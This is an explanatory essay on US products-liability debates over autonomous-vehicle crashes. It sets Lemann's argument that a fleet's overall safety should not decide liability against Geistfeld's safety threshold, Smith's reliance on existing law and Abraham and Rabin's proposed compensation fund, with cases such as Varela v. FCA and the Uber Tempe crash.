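# Alexander Lemann and other tort scholars on liability for autonomous-vehicle crashes

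## Lemann's argument that overall safety should not decide liability

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, most claims over car crashes are against drivers. The injured person tries to show that a driver was careless, and the driver's insurer usually pays. In an autonomous vehicle, software does the driving, so when a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian, there may be no careless driver to sue. The victim's lawyers then turn to the company that made the vehicle. Their claim falls under products liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products.

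Engineers classify how much of the driving a vehicle's software does on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, set by the standards body SAE International. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road. A highly automated vehicle, at Level 4 or 5, drives itself without needing a human to take over. A conventional vehicle relies on a human driver, with or without driver assistance.

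Alexander Lemann argues that aggregate safety, meaning how often a whole fleet or model crashes or injures people, should not decide liability when an automated vehicle injures someone. Many people expect highly automated vehicles to crash far less often than human drivers do, and legal scholars disagree about whether such a record should affect liability. Mark Geistfeld would add a safety threshold to defect law, while Bryant Walker Smith would rely largely on existing law. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would pay victims from a fund that manufacturers finance, without requiring anyone to establish a defect.

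Lemann joined the faculty of Marquette University Law School in 2017 and works mainly on tort law, insurance and the environment, according to the school's page *Alexander Lemann*. He wrote the 2026 edition of a products liability casebook with David Owen and Mary Davis, according to his curriculum vitae. Lemann (2019) set out his position on driverless cars in *Autonomous Vehicles, Technological Progress, and the Scope Problem in Products Liability*, published in a symposium issue of the *Journal of Tort Law*. He argued that the relative safety of these vehicles is irrelevant to whether and how their makers are liable for crashes.

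### Kinds of defect and the tests for them

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, such as a taxi that leaves the factory with a loose sensor cable. The maker is liable for the resulting injury even if it took every possible care. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, so every unit built to that design has it. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they could have avoided if they had known about it.

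Most disputes about driving software concern design, since every vehicle in a fleet runs the same code. Many states use the risk-utility test. The injured person proposes a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible and affordable one that would have reduced or prevented the harm. The court or jury then compares B, the burden of adopting that design, including its cost and any loss of usefulness, with R, the expected harm it would have prevented. The original design is defective if B is smaller than R. Both quantities measure the difference between the product as sold and the same product with one change, so the number of crashes that some other kind of product would have had is not part of the test.

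Other states, or the same states in other cases, use the consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A fleet's overall safety could more easily influence the outcome under this test, because a passenger who knows that the fleet crashes a fifth as often as human drivers may still expect a few crashes. It is also hard to say what an ordinary person expects of a braking algorithm.

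A design claim under the risk-utility test depends on whether the maker's choice was reasonable, even though commentators often call products liability "strict", meaning that the victim need not prove carelessness. W. Bradley Wendel (2018), writing about autonomous vehicles, called it a serious error to treat the modern design test as strict liability in any meaningful sense. He also argued that the test is more than an economic calculation, because juries may interpret "reasonable balance" by their community's ordinary ethical standards.

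### Liability as a policy tool and liability as redress

The choice of test reflects a disagreement about what liability is for. On one view, liability is a policy tool, and rules should be judged by their effects. Hylton (2013) gave such an account for products in general. When buyers can see a product's attractive features but not its risks, makers have too little market incentive to choose safer designs, and liability can correct this. When the risk is open and obvious, buyers can avoid it themselves, and competition should drive out the riskier product if an equally useful, safer one exists.

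On the other view, liability provides redress, a remedy owed to a person because someone wronged them. Philosophers of law often describe this as corrective justice, the idea that a wrongdoer must repair the loss of the particular person wronged. Huberman (2020), in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, applied this idea to injuries from machines whose behaviour comes from machine learning. The two views often lead to the same verdict, but they differ when paying one victim would have bad effects for other people, for instance by delaying a technology that would have spared them a crash. A policy-minded judge has to consider those people, whereas a redress theory excludes them because the dispute is between the maker and the person its product hurt.

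### The argument of the 2019 article

In Lemann's account, most tort scholars look for the liability rule with the best results, one that promotes adoption of a lifesaving technology while leaving makers a reason to keep improving it. Their proposals range from immunity to absolute liability, under which a maker would pay for every crash whether or not anything was wrong with the vehicle. Marchant (2020) is a clear later example of this approach. Marchant predicted that crashes should fall as autonomous vehicles spread, but that the makers' share of liability may rise, and perhaps its total value too, with juries especially harsh towards exotic artificial intelligence. Marchant therefore called for some form of public policy intervention. This argument rests on a prediction about the industry and does not depend on what a particular maker did to a particular victim.

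Lemann contrasts this method with the history of lawsuits over car design. He finds that courts have generally declined to hold makers of older, more dangerous cars liable "simply because they lack the latest safety features". They have also declined to grant immunity to makers of newer, safer cars on the basis of better aggregate performance.

Both patterns concern how widely a court may compare products when it judges one of them defective, which is the scope problem in Lemann's title. If a court may compare a car with every other car on the road, older models look defective because newer ones are safer, and newer models look blameless because older ones are worse. Neither result follows if the court may compare a car only with a modestly altered version of the same car. *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk*, a 1974 federal appeals decision familiar from American casebooks, illustrates the narrow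 approach. A passenger in a Volkswagen microbus was injured when the van struck a telephone pole, and she argued that a standard passenger car would have protected her better. The van's short front end was part of its purpose, so the court refused to judge it by what a differently shaped vehicle could do.

Lemann explains these patterns as places where products liability law provides redress instead of promoting efficient outcomes. If efficiency means getting the safest cars onto the road quickly, courts pursuing it would have imposed liability for every car without the newest equipment, to hurry makers along, and granted immunity for the safest models, to reward makers for their progress. Courts that care whether a defect wronged the plaintiff would do neither.

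Lemann concludes that overall safety should not decide liability for either kind of vehicle. Relying on a human driver does not make a conventional vehicle defective, even if a machine would drive better, and the maker of an autonomous vehicle is not immune when a defect injures someone, even if a human would have driven worse. Scholars had paid much more attention to liability for autonomous vehicles than for conventional ones, and this symmetry is the most distinctive part of his argument. Anyone who wants a fleet's good safety record to protect its maker has to explain why the same comparison should not make every conventional car defective.

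The explanation is the weakest part of Lemann's argument, because an efficiency theorist can account for both patterns without mentioning redress. A maker cannot equip a car with a feature that had not yet been invented when the car was sold, so liability for its absence would change no one's behaviour. Immunity for a car that is safe on average would remove the incentive to make an inexpensive repair to a known fault. Hylton's distinction between open and hidden risks supports much the same conclusion, since every buyer knows that a conventional vehicle needs a driver, but almost no one can see a flaw in driving software. That account is also incomplete, because cars often hit people who did not choose them, and pedestrians exert no pressure on the market. Still, the patterns are compatible with more than one theory of liability, so Lemann needs an independent reason to prefer redress.

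### The deaths attributed to autonomous vehicles

Lemann tested his view on the four deaths that he counted as caused by autonomous vehicles up to 2019. From these he concluded that a car is not defective merely because a human drives it, and that a manufacturer should not be immune from liability when its defective autonomous vehicle kills someone.

The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, shows what such an inquiry looks like. An Uber test vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed her in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. Lemann discussed the crash in *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All*, a January 2020 post on his school's faculty blog, written after the National Transportation Safety Board had adopted its final report. He read the report as describing "programming and human missteps". The investigators had found that the software detected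 Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A lawyer could present that last fault to a jury as an ordinary design defect with an obvious alternative design, without needing statistics about human drivers.

The Tempe crash is an easy case for Lemann, however. No company in 2018 had a long record of driving more safely than people, so none could cite overall safety as an excuse. His thesis is harder to defend only when a fleet has a strong safety record and a victim can still show a defect.

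### *Varela v. FCA* and the missing brakes

Within a year of the article, a court case tested the claim that courts do not treat cars as defective for lacking the newest equipment. In 2015 a 2014 Jeep Grand Cherokee going more than 60 miles per hour hit the back of Melissa Varela's stopped car, injuring her and killing her four-year-old daughter. The Jeep had no automatic emergency braking, a system that detects an imminent collision, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does too little. Fiat Chrysler (FCA) made the system standard on the two most expensive versions of the model and optional on the version that hit Varela's car. She sued, arguing among other things that its absence was a design defect.

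Lemann wrote about the suit in June 2020 in *As We Approach our Autonomous Future*, another post for the Marquette faculty blog. The suit suggested to him that progress in automation might bring new liability for conventional vehicles, a possibility few commentators had noticed. He also restated the scope problem, asking whether a court should compare a car with "the safest cars on the road" or with the typical car that came before it. He answered "maybe so" to the question of whether courts and juries would come to see conventional vehicles as defective. The post is a prediction about what courts might do and does not change his view of what they should do.

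The courts have so far decided only a preliminary question, whether federal law pre-empts, or displaces, Varela's state tort claims. Fiat Chrysler argued that it does. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, had refused to begin making a rule requiring emergency braking, and the company read the refusal as a federal policy of leaving the choice to manufacturers. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case. An appeals court reinstated it in May 2020, and the Arizona Supreme Court sided with Varela on March 1, 2022.

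Justice Montgomery (2022) wrote for that court in *Varela v. FCA US LLC* and reviewed the regulator's reasons one by one. NHTSA had thought that voluntary adoption was going well, that a rule would take three years or longer, and that other work deserved priority. The court held that none of this amounted to a decision that state tort law should not apply to the technology. It overruled *Dashi v. Nissan*, a 2019 Arizona decision that had gone the other way on similar facts, and sent the case back to the trial court, expressly declining to consider the merits. Afterwards FCA told Insurance Journal (2022) that it would present its other defences, blaming an inattentive driver and pointing out that the Jeep had met every federal safety standard. No verdict or settlement has been reported since.

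*Varela* therefore does not refute Lemann's account of the older cases, but it shows how much depends on the word "simply". Varela's alternative design was the same Jeep with emergency braking, an option its maker already sold, so she did not need to compare the Jeep with a driverless car or even a rival's model. Her lawyer put the cost to automakers at about $100 a vehicle and complained that Fiat Chrysler bundled the feature with leather seats and a moonroof. If a jury accepted that figure and treated a death as a loss of $10 million, the feature would pay for itself by preventing one death for every 100,000 cars, even without counting injuries. A verdict for Varela on those grounds would be an ordinary application of the risk-utility test. It would not contradict Lemann's conclusion that a car may rely on a human driver, since a Jeep with emergency braking still needs one.

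It would, though, narrow the historical claim to a modest one, that courts do not treat the absence of a new feature as enough by itself but may do so once the feature is cheap, effective and available. That pattern looks less like a departure from efficiency. Pre-emption also makes the history harder to interpret. In *Geier v. American Honda*, as Montgomery recounts, the US Supreme Court in 2000 barred a suit over a missing airbag because federal regulators had deliberately preserved a mix of restraint systems. In *Williamson v. Mazda* in 2011, it let a suit over a missing shoulder belt proceed because the regulators had allowed a choice mainly on grounds of cost. Neither ruling settled whether the car was defective. Some suits over missing features failed because federal law barred them, and those failures are weak evidence of whether judges were thinking of redress.

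Federal regulators have since changed their minds about emergency braking. Congress ordered a rule in 2021, and NHTSA adopted one in May 2024, which most manufacturers must meet by September 1, 2029. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). In November 2024, it made small corrections to the rule and rejected the industry's larger objections (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). An industry association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the end of February 2025.

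On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking to September 1, 2031. The title of its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is premature, since the agency is still seeking comments and the 2029 deadline stands until it issues a final rule. NHTSA says emergency braking is already standard on almost all new light vehicles, and the dispute is over how well it must work at high speed and in poor light. The rule applies only to new vehicles, so a jury would still have to decide whether a Jeep sold in 2014 was defective without the feature.

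### From past practice to a rule for new technology

Even if Lemann describes the old cases correctly, it does not follow that courts should treat autonomous vehicles the same way, because tort law has changed with technology before. Donald Gifford (2018) traced several such changes. Negligence replaced an older strict standard after industrial machinery arrived, and later came workers' compensation, no-fault schemes for car crashes in some states, and "strict" products liability. In Gifford's model, the choice of rule depends on how often a technology injures people, how badly, how hard the victims' claims are to prove, and how useful the technology is. Gifford predicted that liability for autonomous vehicles would come to resemble workers' compensation, in which the injured person need not prove fault.

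Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, read the past in nearly the opposite way, calling the experts' demands to upend conventional liability "ahistorical", contrary to tort law's fundamental goals, and unnecessary for protecting victims. The scholars disagree partly about which period of history is relevant. Lemann can find continuity within a few decades of car-design litigation, while Gifford finds repeated upheaval across two centuries of tort law. Precedent alone cannot show which period is the right guide to a machine that replaces the driver.

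The analogy with earlier safety features is also open to doubt, because airbags and seat belts reduced injuries but left the human driver as the usual defendant. A highly automated vehicle reduces injuries but also shifts the remaining claims to its manufacturer, which is why Marchant could expect both fewer crashes and more manufacturer liability. Past courts that refused to excuse makers of safer cars were not dealing with companies that stood to become the defendant in nearly every crash involving their products.

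Lemann could get from the old cases to the new rule with the moral premise that a person injured by a defective product is owed a remedy, regardless of what the product does for everyone else. The old cases would then be evidence of a principle that applies no matter who or what is driving. Some of the law directly supports this premise. Montgomery noted that Arizona's constitution protects the right to seek redress for injury, so no statute may abolish it. The legislature there could not simply grant immunity to makers of vehicles with good safety records, whatever the forecasts showed.

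Uncertainty about those forecasts also supports Lemann's argument. *Commuting to Mars*, a published response to Abraham and Rabin, warns that reasoning about technological change "sometimes requires special care" and that their proposal is more definite than the future it is meant for. A rule based on predictions of how safe the vehicles will be, or how quickly people will buy them, is only as reliable as those predictions. Courts therefore have good reason to keep their existing rules by default while such facts remain unsettled. A legislature has much less reason to do so, because it can gather evidence and set up a compensation scheme.

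Lemann's conclusion allows makers to escape liability or share it with drivers. A driver is not solely responsible for a crash just because the car may lawfully depend on a human. Manufacturers of Level 2 systems often argue otherwise, but Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argued that they are probably wrong because current products liability law already offers a way to divide responsibility between driver and maker.

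### One crash in two versions

A hypothetical crash makes the competing rules easier to compare. A driverless taxi fleet has 20 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers have 100, and one of its taxis hits a cyclist. In version A, the software ran as designed, but a known, affordable design change would have prevented the crash. In version B, no feasible design would have prevented it.

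In version A, the maker is liable on Lemann's view because the cyclist can show a reasonable alternative design, which means the software had a design defect. The 80 crashes that the fleet avoided do not defeat the claim, because avoiding them benefited other people. A scholar who treats liability as a policy tool might well agree, because liability would push the maker to adopt the cheap fix. The two would disagree if the cost of such claims threatened to keep the taxis off the road. Human drivers would have 80 more injury crashes than the fleet over the same distance, and the policy-minded scholar would have to weigh those crashes against the cyclist's claim.

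In version B the maker is not liable under the ordinary design test, which Lemann would leave in place. No alternative design was available, the software worked as designed, and nothing suggests that a warning would have helped. The fleet's record does not affect this result either. The maker would still escape liability if its taxis crashed as often as human drivers, so long as no feasible design could have avoided hitting this cyclist. A lawyer in a state that uses the consumer-expectations test might still argue that people expect a driverless taxi not to hit cyclists. Unless that argument succeeds, the cyclist or the cyclist's own insurer bears the loss, as happens today after a crash that no careful driver could have avoided.

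## Keeping the defect test: Geistfeld's safety threshold and Smith's reliance on existing law

Mark Geistfeld, who teaches at New York University School of Law, would use a fleet's safety record to settle many of the claims that Lemann wants courts to decide on the facts of the crash. He set out his scheme in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (*California Law Review*, 2017). It keeps the familiar kinds of defect but changes how a maker can prove that its driving software is reasonably safe.

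Geistfeld's main concern is uncertainty about liability. Pankey (2023), in *Where Tech Meets Tort*, traces it to differences among the states. Most use the risk-utility test, but some still consider consumer expectations, so a company selling the same vehicle nationwide cannot tell how much liability it will face. Geistfeld believes this uncertainty slows the development of a technology that he predicts will prevent 21,700 road deaths a year in the United States once 90 percent of vehicles are autonomous.

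### Why a crash by working software raises a design question

Geistfeld argues that a passenger who has no control over the vehicle cannot have driven carelessly, so the manufacturer is responsible for how the vehicle drives. In his view, if a sensor fails or the code contains an error, the vehicle has malfunctioned and the manufacturer is strictly liable. If everything worked as intended and the vehicle still crashed, the fault can lie only in the design or in what the manufacturer told buyers about the risk.

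Lemann would reject Geistfeld's next step. Because the same operating system drives every vehicle in the fleet, Geistfeld treats it as a single driver and argues that a court should judge its conduct by its whole record. The fleet's performance data would then matter much more than the circumstances of one crash.

Shared software does not by itself justify that step, because every design defect is common to all units built to the design, and courts still examine the particular feature that injured the plaintiff. A better reason is that changes to driving software have side effects. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) warned that a company might choose an approach that reduces total injuries and then be sued by someone whom a different algorithm would have spared. The firm believed such suits would weaken the incentive to develop the safer approach.

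The ordinary risk-utility test can already account for this. Suppose earlier braking would prevent three injuries to cyclists but cause five more in rear-end collisions. The change would make the vehicle more dangerous overall, so it is not a reasonable alternative design. A court would need fleet data, but only to compare the fleet's safety with and without the change.

### The threshold, the warning and the claims that survive

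Geistfeld's test compares the fleet with human drivers instead. A maker satisfies its duty to design the software reasonably if premarket testing shows the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. If conventional vehicles have 100 crashes over a given distance, the fleet may have no more than 50, the point at which it prevents as many crashes as it still has.

The maker must also warn consumers that a fully working system will sometimes crash. Geistfeld would have the maker disclose the vehicle's risk-adjusted yearly insurance premium. Insurers can calculate one premium for the whole fleet because all its vehicles drive the same way, and a buyer can compare premiums without understanding the software. According to Pankey, Geistfeld expects an adequate warning to defeat claims of malfunction as well, since buyers will know that a crash does not mean the system broke down.

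A maker that passes the test and gives the warning would still face several kinds of claim:

- strict liability for hardware that malfunctions
- strict liability for programming errors and, with a qualification, for crashes caused by hackers
- negligence, if it designed the vehicle to protect its customers at the expense of bystanders
- negligence for breaking a federal safety rule, where the breach itself establishes carelessness

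Much would depend on how courts distinguished a programming error from a poor design choice. The software in the Uber vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber would be strictly liable if that was an error, however safe its fleet was, but a good enough safety record could defeat the claim if it was part of the design. Lawyers would have every reason to dispute the classification, and the scheme would then lose some of the certainty Geistfeld wants.

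The warning also does little for people outside the vehicle. A pedestrian does not see the premium and cannot choose a safer model. Geistfeld recognised a similar problem in an April 2018 article in Time about two deaths. Joshua Brown, who died in a Tesla using Autopilot, had chosen to use the technology, but Herzberg had never agreed to take part in Uber's testing. Geistfeld described tort liability as protection against harm from risks people have not consented to, and said Herzberg's family had a right of recourse if a defect or an unreasonably dangerous testing programme caused her death. Uber had by then settled with the family for an undisclosed sum.

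That reasoning is close to Lemann's idea of redress. It is also in tension with the threshold, because a pedestrian hit by a car from a fleet that passes the test did not consent to the risk any more than Herzberg did. The bystander claim in Geistfeld's list covers only designs that treat bystanders worse than customers, so it would not help a pedestrian injured by a flaw that endangers everyone equally.

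### Abraham and Rabin's objection

Abraham and Rabin (2019) raise two objections to the threshold in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. They consider it too easy to meet, since forecasts suggested that highly automated vehicles would cut crashes by as much as 80 to 90 percent. They also argue that products liability law has never judged a design by comparing it with the designs it made obsolete. For example, a chainsaw's trigger guard may be defective even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard, and an MRI machine may be defective even if it is twice as safe as the X-ray machine it replaces.

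Raising the threshold would answer the first objection. A rule requiring a fleet to be five or ten times as safe as human drivers would be harder to satisfy, and regulators could keep raising the threshold. But if the chainsaw example is right, the rule would still use the wrong comparison. A saw with a badly designed guard might be ten times as safe as a saw without one, even if a better guard would cost only a dollar.

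The chainsaw example makes nearly the same point as Lemann's argument about the scope problem, that an improvement over an older kind of product does not excuse a defect in the new one. Lemann goes further by applying the same rule to conventional vehicles. Abraham and Rabin, by contrast, would eventually replace the defect test with a compensation fund because driving software is difficult to judge.

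Geistfeld had anticipated part of the objection. In a passage that Abraham and Rabin quote, he calls for "a different baseline of comparison" once autonomous vehicles become the norm. He considers conventional vehicles a defensible baseline for now because they are what most people would otherwise use. This is a fair reply to the charge of obsolescence, since a car with a human driver is hardly obsolete while most cars still have one. But it does not address the example of the cheap guard, because a known flaw in driving software that is inexpensive to fix is no harder to fix while most cars have human drivers.

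### What the threshold would mean for a fleet like Waymo's

Suppose that a driverless-taxi company such as Waymo had driven 270 million miles with 80 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a reduction at the lower end of the forecasts that Abraham and Rabin mention. Measured by injury crashes, its fleet would be five times as safe as those drivers and would easily pass Geistfeld's test.

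If premarket tests had shown the same result and the company had given the required warning, people hurt in the 20 remaining crashes would lose most claims that its working software was badly designed. The 80 percent figure doesn't show how many of those crashes an affordable change could have prevented.

Geistfeld's test also requires proof before the vehicles go on sale, and the amount of driving needed depends heavily on what the test counts. Smith's *Automated Driving and Product Liability* (2017) gives national figures of about 35,000 deaths a year over about three trillion miles, or roughly 1.17 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate were half that, or 0.58, the probability of no deaths in *n* hundred million miles would be *e* to the power of −0.58*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 5.1. A company would therefore need about 510 million miles without a death,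 more than the 270 million in the example, to show with 95 percent confidence that its fleet was more than twice as safe.

Injury rates are easier to test than death rates because injuries are far more common. Smith's figure of nearly four million injuries a year is about 1.3 per million miles, and by the same calculation 4.5 million miles without an injury would be enough. A fleet that injured some people would need to drive further. A regulator could run a premarket test based on injuries, but it would have to assume that a fleet with few injuries would also have few deaths.

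Some writers doubt that such comparisons should decide the matter, even when the numbers are sound. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a sceptic who points out that a company testing a cancer drug cannot excuse a death by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the statistical case for the vehicles compelling. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* makes a similar argument from safety engineering, adding legal and ethical considerations to the technical question of whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads.

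### The federal regulator's part

Geistfeld wants NHTSA, rather than the courts of fifty states, to decide how much testing is enough by specifying the road conditions, the number of miles and the measures of performance. Pankey agrees that the agency is better placed than judges, who are generalists, and notes that the public could comment on a proposed rule before it took effect. Geistfeld counts two new regulations, one on testing and one on disclosing the risk. Pankey counts compulsory software updates after sale as a third, which would require the maker to correct the whole fleet when one vehicle meets a hazard its software cannot handle.

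In most states, a maker that complied with these rules would also satisfy its duty under tort law, and in the others, federal law would pre-empt the claim. Pre-emption is not certain, however, because NHTSA's standards normally set a minimum and leave juries free to expect more. The agency would probably have to make clear that it had deliberately chosen the threshold to balance safety against the spread of the technology, much as regulators had done with the airbag rules in *Geier*.

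Geistfeld returned to the subject in *The Regulatory Sweet Spot for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in the *Wake Forest Law Review* in 2018. In *How Novel Is Tort Liability for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a podcast interview for the law firm Tucker Ellis, he again defended performance-based regulation, which he expects to give makers certainty without holding back improvements. He does not support unconditional federal protection for makers, however. In Time, he attacked the AV START Act, a Senate bill that would have removed tort claims over the testing of driverless cars before any federal safety standard had replaced them. He expected that gap to last at least three to five years.

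Fodouop (2023), in a student note in the *New York University Law Review*, also preferred regulation to tort but would have the regulator revise its standards after each crash. Every crash could then still reveal a fault that the maker has to correct, which is not the case under a fixed threshold. But the injured person might receive nothing, and what the injured person receives is the part of tort law that matters most to Lemann.

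Federal policy has moved slowly towards any of these schemes. On March 10, 2022, NHTSA issued a rule adapting its occupant-protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels, which Pankey took as a sign that sweeping reform was unlikely soon. On April 24, 2025, the Transportation Department announced an Automated Vehicle Framework. The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* describes its measures as simpler reporting requirements, easier testing of prototypes and a clearer path to commercial use. None of these sets a crash rate that a fleet must beat.

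Three months later, Owens (2025), a former acting head of NHTSA who now works for the autonomous-vehicle company Nuro, was still calling for a national safety framework. *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* urged the agency to build one with its existing powers. The states have meanwhile adopted what ArentFox Schiff's *Autonomous Vehicles* calls a patchwork of approaches to testing and deployment, with no uniform framework for liability. Lawyers for injured people are beginning to rely on the consumer-expectations test, whose uneven use among the states was one source of Geistfeld's concern.

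### Smith's larger share of a smaller total

Bryant Walker Smith, of the University of South Carolina, is much less worried by the lack of a federal rule. In his 2017 article in the *Michigan State Law Review*, he wrote that "the liability problem" can mean either a question that deserves study or an obstacle that someone must remove before the vehicles can go on sale. He thought commentators had moved too quickly to the second meaning, and he set out to estimate how large the supposed obstacle was.

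He predicted that the industry would bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie". Automated vehicles should crash less, so the total cost of crashes should fall. But software would make the driving decisions, so a larger share of the remaining crashes would lead to claims against manufacturers. The industry could therefore pay more even as the total fell. Suppose crashes now cost $100 and manufacturers pay $2. If automation reduced the cost to $20 and manufacturers paid half, their bill would rise to $10 while the total fell by $80.

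Marchant's warning that makers may end up paying more is therefore compatible with Smith's forecast. Marchant and Smith differ over whether the increase calls for new policy. Smith concluded that, under conservative assumptions, the industry's costs would be large "but not extraordinarily so". In Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, Robert Rabin similarly predicted far fewer accident claims on roads dominated by autonomous vehicles, with a much higher proportion of them about product defects.

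Smith offered his numbers only as order-of-magnitude estimates. For simplicity, he assumed that every vehicle would drive itself on every trip, an assumption he called "pure fantasy". This makes his estimates easy to compare with present crash figures, but it leaves out the long period in which automated vehicles share the road with human drivers. Smith acknowledged that encounters between the two may be especially difficult and will raise their own questions of product liability. His estimate is more useful for judging whether the industry could survive its liability than for predicting what a company will owe in the next few years.

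His case for existing law also depends on how companies deal with the cost of liability. He separates exposure, the amount a company will have to pay, from uncertainty about that amount. A company that can predict its exposure can include it in the price of the car. The higher price may make an automated car look expensive beside a conventional one, whose buyer pays for much of the crash risk later through insurance premiums. Uncertainty can do more damage, since a company may delay its product or charge extra in case claims turn out to be high.

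Smith suggested that selling rides instead of vehicles would ease both difficulties. Passengers would avoid a large upfront payment, and the company could adjust its fares as it learned what its crashes cost. Waymo's taxi service works this way. Geistfeld would reduce uncertainty by changing what a court considers, while Smith expects businesses to manage much of it themselves.

Smith was also the reporter, or principal drafter, for the Uniform Law Commission's Uniform Automated Operation of Vehicles Act of 2019, a model statute for the states. Under it, a company registers as an "automated driving provider" and becomes the driver under traffic law while its vehicles drive themselves. This gives the police and licensing officials someone to hold responsible for a traffic violation. An injured person who claims a design defect would still have to prove it.

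Smith and Lemann both conclude that courts can apply existing product liability law to automated vehicles, but Smith's conclusion depends on facts that could change. He judges liability by whether it compensates victims and encourages reasonable safety, and says that neither automated driving nor product liability "exists to promote the other". He would have reason to reconsider if claims became so expensive that safer vehicles disappeared from the roads, or if victims recovered less money than they do now from careless drivers. He thinks the shift to product liability improves compensation only if it makes more of the cost of crashes recoverable. For Lemann, neither outcome would change what a manufacturer owes someone injured by its defective product.

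### The cyclist's claim under each approach

The hypothetical taxi fleet has 20 injury crashes where human drivers have 100, so it easily passes Geistfeld's test. In version A, where a known and affordable change would have saved the cyclist, the design claim would probably fail if premarket tests showed a similar record and the maker gave the warning. The cyclist could still win by showing a programming error or a design that favoured passengers over people outside the taxi. If Pankey's third rule were in force and the maker knew of the fault after sale but didn't send out a correction, it might also have breached federal law. Smith would leave the claim to the existing design test, so the cyclist would win for the same reason as under Lemann's view. The payment would be part of the industry's larger share.

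In version B, no feasible design would have prevented the crash, and the maker is not liable on any of the three views. The result could be less clear under Geistfeld's scheme if the fleet had 60 crashes instead of 20. The fleet would then miss the threshold, and if NHTSA had made the threshold compulsory, selling the taxis would break a federal rule. The cyclist could sue for that breach, but would still have to show that the breach caused a crash that no feasible design could have avoided.

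## Replacing the defect test: Abraham and Rabin's compensation fund

Lemann, Geistfeld and Smith would all leave the cyclist in version B without a claim against the taxi's maker, because no feasible design could have prevented the crash. Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Robert Rabin of Stanford would compensate that cyclist through Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER), a proposed national fund financed by makers of highly automated vehicles. The fund would pay injured people whether or not the vehicle was defective.

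Abraham and Rabin would keep the defect test for now. They expect existing law to handle vehicles up to Level 3, though with some strain. A Level 3 vehicle drives itself at times but needs a human ready to take over. They think existing law will become unworkable once vehicles that need no driver are common.

### Why "defect" might stop working

Warning claims would mostly disappear, since a vehicle that never hands over control has no driver to warn. Design claims would remain, and Abraham and Rabin expect them to become very expensive. They imagine a Level 3 car that fails to detect a cyclist because of the background of sky and sun. The cyclist would have to prove, probably through competing expert testimony, that a reasonable alternative design would have detected him.

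The proof would get harder with highly automated vehicles. If most vehicles run much the same software, the cyclist may find no rival design to compare with the one that failed. Software that learns from data gathered on the road also keeps changing, and its maker may claim the details as trade secrets. The consumer-expectations test is little help at present, because courts often refuse to apply it to complex products. Abraham and Rabin argue that this refusal will no longer be a rational reason to deny compensation once software causes nearly all the injuries.

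They support the point about cost with older studies of ordinary car crashes. A 1987 study found that legal fees on both sides took 45 cents of every dollar spent. A 1991 study estimated that a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs from 33 percent to 26 percent. That saving is modest but might be larger where every claim needs a software expert. Ryan Calo, who wrote *Commuting to Mars*, gives an example of how much expertise a software question can require. When Congress told the Department of Transportation to find out whether a software fault was making Toyotas accelerate suddenly, the department had to ask NASA for help, and NASA took four months to clear the software.

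But juries can judge some driving software without knowing how it works. Nobody needs training in machine learning to recognise the crosswalk flaw in the software of the car that killed Elaine Herzberg. An expert could also run the sensor data from a crash through a later version of the software and show that it brakes in time. Frequent updates would then help the victim by supplying alternative designs, although American evidence rules often restrict the use of a later repair to prove a defect. Abraham and Rabin concede in a footnote that onboard recorders may make the causes of crashes easier to identify.

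Abraham and Rabin's argument is more convincing when software has learned to recognise cyclists from examples and misses one at dusk. No engineer wrote a faulty rule that a lawyer could point to. More training on dusk scenes might fix the error but make the software worse at something else, and only the maker has the data to check. Abraham and Rabin are probably right about these crashes, but they have not shown how common they will be. That matters because MER would also abolish the claims of people who could easily prove a defect.

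### The rules of the fund

Congress would create MER through a federal statute that pre-empts inconsistent state law. Carmakers sell the same vehicle nationwide, and Abraham and Rabin regard variation among state laws as one of the industry's main complaints. A federal statute could also override provisions such as Arizona's constitutional right to seek redress. Calo objects that the statute would stop states from experimenting, whereas workers' compensation, the apparent model for MER, is state law and can vary from state to state.

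The fund would start when about 25 percent of registered vehicles were highly automated, a figure Abraham and Rabin call a placeholder. They would wait because they think putting a small number of new vehicles under a separate regime would be unfair and politically unwise. They considered letting manufacturers join earlier by choice, but feared that a company facing many design suits would join to save on legal costs instead of redesigning its vehicles.

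The fund would cover bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists could all claim. Someone who stepped directly in front of a vehicle, or cycled into the back of one that was stopping properly, would get nothing, because Abraham and Rabin would not treat the vehicle's operation as the source of the injury. They expect such cases to be rare.

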